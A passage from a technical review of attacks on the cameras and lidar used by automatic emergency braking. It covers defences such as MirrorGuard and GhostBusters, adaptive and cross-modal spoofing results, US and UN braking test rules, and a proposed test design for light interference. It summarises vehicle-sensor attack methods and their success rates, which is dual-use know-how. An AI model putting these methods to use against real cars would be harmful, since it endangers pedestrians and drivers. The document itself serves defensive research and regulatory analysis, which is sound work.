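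Bouferroum and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, assuming an attacker who knew every setting in MirrorGuard and used brighter reflections to try to defeat its darkness test. At about twice the recorded brightness, MirrorGuard still removed 89.30% of the false points in the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and the simulated car did not stop in any of ten runs. A version without the darkness test removed 89.2% of the false points in the recordings even when those points were 100 times brighter.

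An attacker could try to make MirrorGuard remove points from real obstacles by placing a false vehicle next to them. In tests of this attack, it removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's, which should usually leave enough for detection. MirrorGuard does not cover curved or moving mirrors, so an informed attacker could still use one.

Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters against eight attacks that use full knowledge of its networks to calculate changes to an image. On average, the combined system's accuracy was more than 50% higher than that of any of its four networks alone. A change that fools the light network may not fool the depth network, and an attacker with a projector has little control over the shape of the surface behind the picture. These tests also used road signs, so attacks on a version for pedestrians could have different results.

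Retraining was less effective against attacks adapted to the retrained networks. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* reports that retraining stereo networks on known deceptive patterns made them highly resistant to those patterns. However, a new search against the retrained networks again found patterns that caused substantial depth errors, so retraining had not removed the underlying weakness.

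Domeke and colleagues did not test exposure rejection against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to affect several exposures or keep each change below the filter's threshold. Feldman and colleagues argue that Caracetamol is safe from calculated pixel changes because nobody can add them to emergency lighting, but that does not rule out simpler adaptations, such as a different lamp. The artificial lights in Caracetamol's main training set were all red or blue, and the researchers did not test whether another colour or a particular flash pattern could defeat it.

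Comparing sensors also offers less protection if an attacker can deceive both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes using an infrared laser to create a false object in the camera image and adding a matching one to the lidar data. In 400 simulated attacks on PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar data, 85.5% succeeded, with an average detection confidence of 0.75 for false vehicles and 0.56 for false pedestrians. The claim that a system combining both sensors would accept the matching objects is based on analysis rather than these simulations. On a real road, the attacker would have to keep the two false objects aligned in position and time as the car moved.

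## What safety tests and regulations check

Manufacturers design AEB partly around the tests it has to pass. If no test includes glare or flashing light, they have less reason to pay for the defences described above. Official tests have an advantage over most attack studies because they measure whether a moving car stops. But they take place in clean, predictable conditions, and some explicitly exclude cases where the camera is dazzled.

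### The American track tests

NHTSA's 2024 rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is in the US government's online legal code. It requires AEB to work between 10 and 145 km/h when a vehicle is ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h when a pedestrian is. The track tests cover part of that range:

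| Obstacle | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–100 km/h | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–100 km/h | Day |
| Braking vehicle, initially 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
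| Adult walking in the car's direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

In the first two tests, AEB has to stop the car on its own from speeds of up to 80 km/h. Above that speed, the test equipment also presses the brake pedal about a second after the collision warning, but only hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), so AEB has to supply the rest of the braking.

The car fails if it touches the target at all. Manufacturers asked for some tolerance, such as allowing contact at up to 10 km/h or accepting five successes in seven runs. NHTSA (2024) rejected both requests. Even an intermittent perception error could therefore make a car fail, if the test conditions triggered the error.

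NHTSA's test conditions make it unlikely that the tests will reveal errors caused by light. Daytime tests need at least 2,000 lux and are not run when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's line of travel, ahead or behind. NHTSA also does not test in rain, fog or smoke. The sensors must be clean, and the area within 7.4 metres of the car's path must be clear of other objects. These limits make results repeatable, which matters when a failure can keep a car off the market, but they also exclude the low sun that drivers meet on ordinary commutes. No scenario requires a flashing light or reflective clothing.

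Night tests take place at 0.2 lux or less, once with the car's low beams and once with its high beams. These conditions are demanding, since one car in the IIHS clothing tests did not slow for any dummy on an unlit road. The tests could push manufacturers towards cameras and detectors that work better in the dark. However, all the tests with a vehicle ahead take place by day. The standard requires AEB to operate in darkness too, but no track test checks whether a car stops for a parked vehicle at night, with or without flashing emergency lights.

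### False braking and malfunction warnings

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking, both by day at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long, and it can return a strong radar echo although the car can safely cross it. In the other, the car drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The car fails either test if AEB adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration, so AEB may still brake lightly.

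These are common causes of confusion on real roads, but neither resembles a projected pedestrian or a false distance from a stereo camera. A few successful runs also provide little evidence about rare errors. The last-resort brake described at the start braked needlessly in 1.12% of harmless trials with crossing traffic. If each run had that risk independently, a car would complete ten runs without a needless stop 89% of the time.

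The standard also requires AEB to check itself continuously and to show the driver a warning light if it can no longer meet the requirements. It explicitly requires this even when the only cause is an obstructed sensor. Dirt on a lens clearly counts, but glare is harder to classify because nothing covers the lens. If the software recognises the glare and limits AEB, the standard arguably requires a warning. Software that doesn't recognise the glare won't trigger one, and none of the standard's track tests would reveal that failure.

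Manufacturers asked NHTSA for clearer terms and a test procedure for the warning light. NHTSA refused in 2024, saying the requirement was adequate as written. In 2026 it proposed procedures to verify that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. The announcement does not mention glare.

### The proposed delay to 2031

The tests become compulsory for most new cars built from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving this date to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles would have until September 2032 instead of 2030.

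NHTSA's two-year extension of the automatic emergency braking deadline is still a proposal, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. IIHS correctly wrote a week after the announcement that NHTSA was "seeking to extend" the deadline.

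The agency's main reason is that preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. NHTSA wants the extra time to prevent a premature rollout and is asking for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected stops.

In 2024 NHTSA had defended the 2029 date with some confidence. In the agency's tests, a car that cost less than the average new car had already met the requirements, although its maker had not designed it to do so. NHTSA also cited IIHS results in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024.

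The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. A daytime test at 70 km/h is much less demanding than the standard's hardest requirements, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main industry group, objected that even the best car had not avoided contact in every run under the most demanding condition. The alliance has also challenged the standard in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

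Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), its president, Cathy Chase, pointed out that the original rule gave manufacturers more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy self-driving vehicles faster, since they rely on automatic braking too.

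The 90% figure is the weaker part of this argument, because "some form of AEB" may only meet the modest 2016 pledge. The objection about lead time is stronger, especially as the best systems improved quickly. Harris and colleagues quote NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The delay would postpone night tests that might improve cameras and detectors in the conditions where flashing lamps and reflective strips cause the most trouble. It would not remove any direct protection against glare or flashing light, because the standard has no test for either.

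### UN Regulation 152 and Euro NCAP

UN Regulation 152 is the equivalent standard in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply UN vehicle rules. The EU's official Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), covers passenger cars and light vans and includes amendments up to September 2023. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) is based on the same regulation.

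The regulation is less demanding than FMVSS 127. It covers speeds of up to 60 km/h, and at the upper end of that range a car only has to slow down by a set amount before impact. It applies to collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, and a 2020 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, added bicycles. Its performance figures apply only in daylight of at least 1,000 lux for vehicles and 2,000 lux for pedestrians, and only when nothing, such as direct sunlight, blinds the sensors. Outside these conditions, AEB must not switch itself off or change its behaviour unreasonably.

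A UN working group is now revising the regulation and has until September 2028 to deliver the text. Its terms of reference, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, include requirements for pedestrians at night, higher speeds and a study of how to avoid false braking. The terms do not mention glare or flashing light.

False braking is on the list partly because of experience on the road. In September 2025, France told the UN's vehicle automation group that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports of false braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). France also raised a fatal crash in Paris. The manufacturers' representative replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator, and that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in the city. The reports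 are complaints rather than confirmed faults, so they don't show how often false braking happens. The regulation already includes an assessment of false reactions, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* shows that the UN revised this assessment in 2021.

Another pending amendment would require a collision warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or when braking starts if the danger appears too late for that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026). Most drivers need longer than 0.8 seconds to react, so AEB would often brake before they do. The same proposal sets the minimum braking demand at 5.0 m/s². In the earlier example at 50 km/h, that deceleration left a car only 0.21 seconds to recover from a perception error.

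Euro NCAP, in contrast, rates cars so that buyers can compare them, and manufacturers take part because a poor result can hurt sales. Its pedestrian tests have included approach speeds of up to 60 km/h, day and night. Euro NCAP has also told its laboratories not to drive towards or away from direct sun in daytime tests, so its ratings, like the regulations, have not covered those conditions. In 2026 it introduced a rating scheme that scores crash avoidance as one of four separate areas.

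The ADAC results showed that a car that stops for an ordinary dummy may still hit a road worker or schoolchild in reflective clothing. Rating programmes can close such gaps faster than regulators. In 2024, IIHS introduced a harder vehicle test that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets, and it reports that manufacturers responded. Adding a reflective jacket to a test would cost much less than adding a new target vehicle.

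### Where security rules and safety standards divide

Brake tests check whether a car can handle a given scene, while security rules require its manufacturer to consider what an attacker might do. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity and to assess the risks to each type of vehicle it sells. American law has no equivalent approval requirement.

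Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. An annex lists threats that manufacturers have to consider, including interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, which gives some support for including attacks through a radar or a camera. But that entry belongs to a group about connected functions, such as remote keys and telematics, and the regulation does not set a test with a lamp, laser or projector. Whether a manufacturer examines attacks that use a flashing light depends largely on its own risk assessment and on how thorough the approval authority is.

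The international standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to assess cybersecurity risks in vehicles. Engineers identify what could go wrong, rate the harm, work out how an attacker could cause it and judge how feasible that would be. They then decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. Missed braking for a pedestrian would rate as severe harm. An attack with a lamp would need little expertise or equipment, but it works only at short range and the attacker has little time as the car passes. A laser combined with a printed patch needs much more knowledge of the car. Engineers can use the method to assess both attacks, but it does not require any particular defence, and two competent teams could reach different decisions about the lamp.

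Two further standards cover hazards that arise without an attacker. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera chip, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. They place environmental interference with sensors under ISO 21448. For example, a camera dazzled by low sun is not strictly faulty, but the sun triggers a hazard that the manufacturer should have analysed.

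ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to security standards. Flashing lights that disrupt a camera are therefore treated as a safety problem if they come from a police car, but as a security problem if an attacker uses them. If a company divides the work the same way, its safety and security teams may each reasonably expect the other to handle such lights. The practical solution is for both teams to use the same track results, because a defence that keeps the obstacle visible to the system works whether or not the interference is deliberate.

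Tesla thanked Feldman and colleagues for the PaniCar findings but replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty, the programme through which it pays researchers who report security flaws. The bounty's scope only determines which reports Tesla pays for, so the reply isn't evidence that the company ignored them. The exclusion does remove one incentive for outside researchers to look for such weaknesses. Tesla's wording also fits the case poorly, because emergency lights are a normal part of traffic.

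### A sound test of light interference

A test of light interference could start from an existing track scenario and change only the light. The motoring organisations did the equivalent with clothing, which is why their results are easy to interpret. For a flashing lamp, four conditions would separate the possible causes:

| Light condition | What a comparison with the other conditions reveals |
|---|---|
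| Lamp off | How often the car fails anyway |
| Steady light of the same average brightness | The effect of added brightness |
| Randomly timed flashes of the same average brightness | The effect of flashing in general |
| The flash pattern under study | Any additional effect of its timing |

Domeke and colleagues used such controls in their indoor tests of FLASH, but not in their trial with a parked car. Suppose a car hits the dummy in 2 of 20 runs with the lamp off, 11 with steady light and 12 with the flash pattern. Brightness would then account for most of the extra collisions, and a filter that rejects inconsistent exposures would probably prevent few of them. Without the steady-light runs, the same data would look like strong evidence that the camera handles flashes badly.

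The car has to be moving during the test, because the obstacle's size in the image, the angle of the light and the time left to brake all change as the car approaches. The main result should be whether the car hits the target and, if so, how fast. Detection confidence helps explain a failure but can't replace this measurement. Testers should also record when the warning and the braking begin, and whether the car reports that its camera is impaired.

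Every light condition also needs runs on a clear road. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass by making AEB brake whenever it detects glare, which would make the car dangerous to follow. Day and night need separate results because fine rolling-shutter stripes are strongest in good light, while FLASH is strongest in darkness. Testers should mix the order of the conditions so that fading daylight or warming brakes do not affect one condition more than the others.

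With four light conditions, two times of day, and an obstacle either present or absent, there are already 16 combinations. Twenty runs of each would take 320 runs at a single speed. Even then, the results could not rule out fairly common failures. If a car succeeds in all 20 runs of one combination, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate is still about 14%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

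Testers would need about 300 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%. Rare false braking is therefore hard to measure on a track, so they would also need records from long periods of ordinary driving.

These tests should be run on a closed track with soft targets, because a light that can dazzle a camera may also dazzle another driver, and a car that brakes for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. Testers also have to limit how much of the light reaches anyone's eyes, including those of the person in the test car.

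#### Simulated faults as a first step

Track time is expensive, so researchers can first use software to find the conditions worth testing on a track. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues released an open-source toolkit that adds faults to recorded sensor data. Of its 94 routines, 41 alter camera images, 27 alter lidar data and 26 alter radar data. Each fault has four levels of severity, and the toolkit labels every affected image or scan with the type of fault, its severity and the part of the sensor involved.

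The original recording can serve as the control, since it differs from the altered version only in the added fault. The toolkit can also add faults to unbroken runs of images, which are harder for an object tracker to follow an object through than scattered faults. Researchers could use it to find how long a run must be before a particular tracker fails, and to check whether a system detects that its camera has become unreliable.

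Possenti and colleagues demonstrated the routines on Boreas, a collection of recorded drives, and did not measure braking. A recording cannot show the effect of braking, because the next image stays the same whatever the software decides. A closed-loop simulator solves this problem, and the researchers mention one such tool, CarFASE, which has added brightness faults to openpilot in the CARLA simulator. Any simulated fault still needs checking against a real camera, because the simulation may omit the flare or exposure behaviour that causes the failure.

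The second example links perception to stopping distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, all from or formerly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran five object detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign and compared the findings with footage from a test vehicle. They calculated the distance a car needs for a comfortable stop:

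stopping distance = *s* × *r* ÷ 3.6 + *s*² ÷ (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the result is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. The detectors have to identify the sign with confidence before the car gets that close. This is a better criterion than average accuracy because it excludes correct detections that come too late to help. It is also stricter on a wet road, where the car has to recognise the sign from about twice as far away.

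Dim light, such as from fog or a low sun, affected the detectors most, and all conditions impaired them more at longer distances. The low-sun result reflects reduced light on the scene, so it doesn't show how glare in the lens affects detection.

Vassilev and colleagues judged the detectors by their average confidence and used the spread between them to indicate uncertainty. The average alone can mislead. If four detectors report a stop sign with 0.9 confidence and the fifth misses it, the average is still 0.72, but a car that uses the fifth detector would not detect the sign. The standard deviation of 0.36 reveals the disagreement. To test AEB this way, researchers would have to replace the stop sign with vehicles and pedestrians, use the detector installed in the car, and let its output control the brakes.
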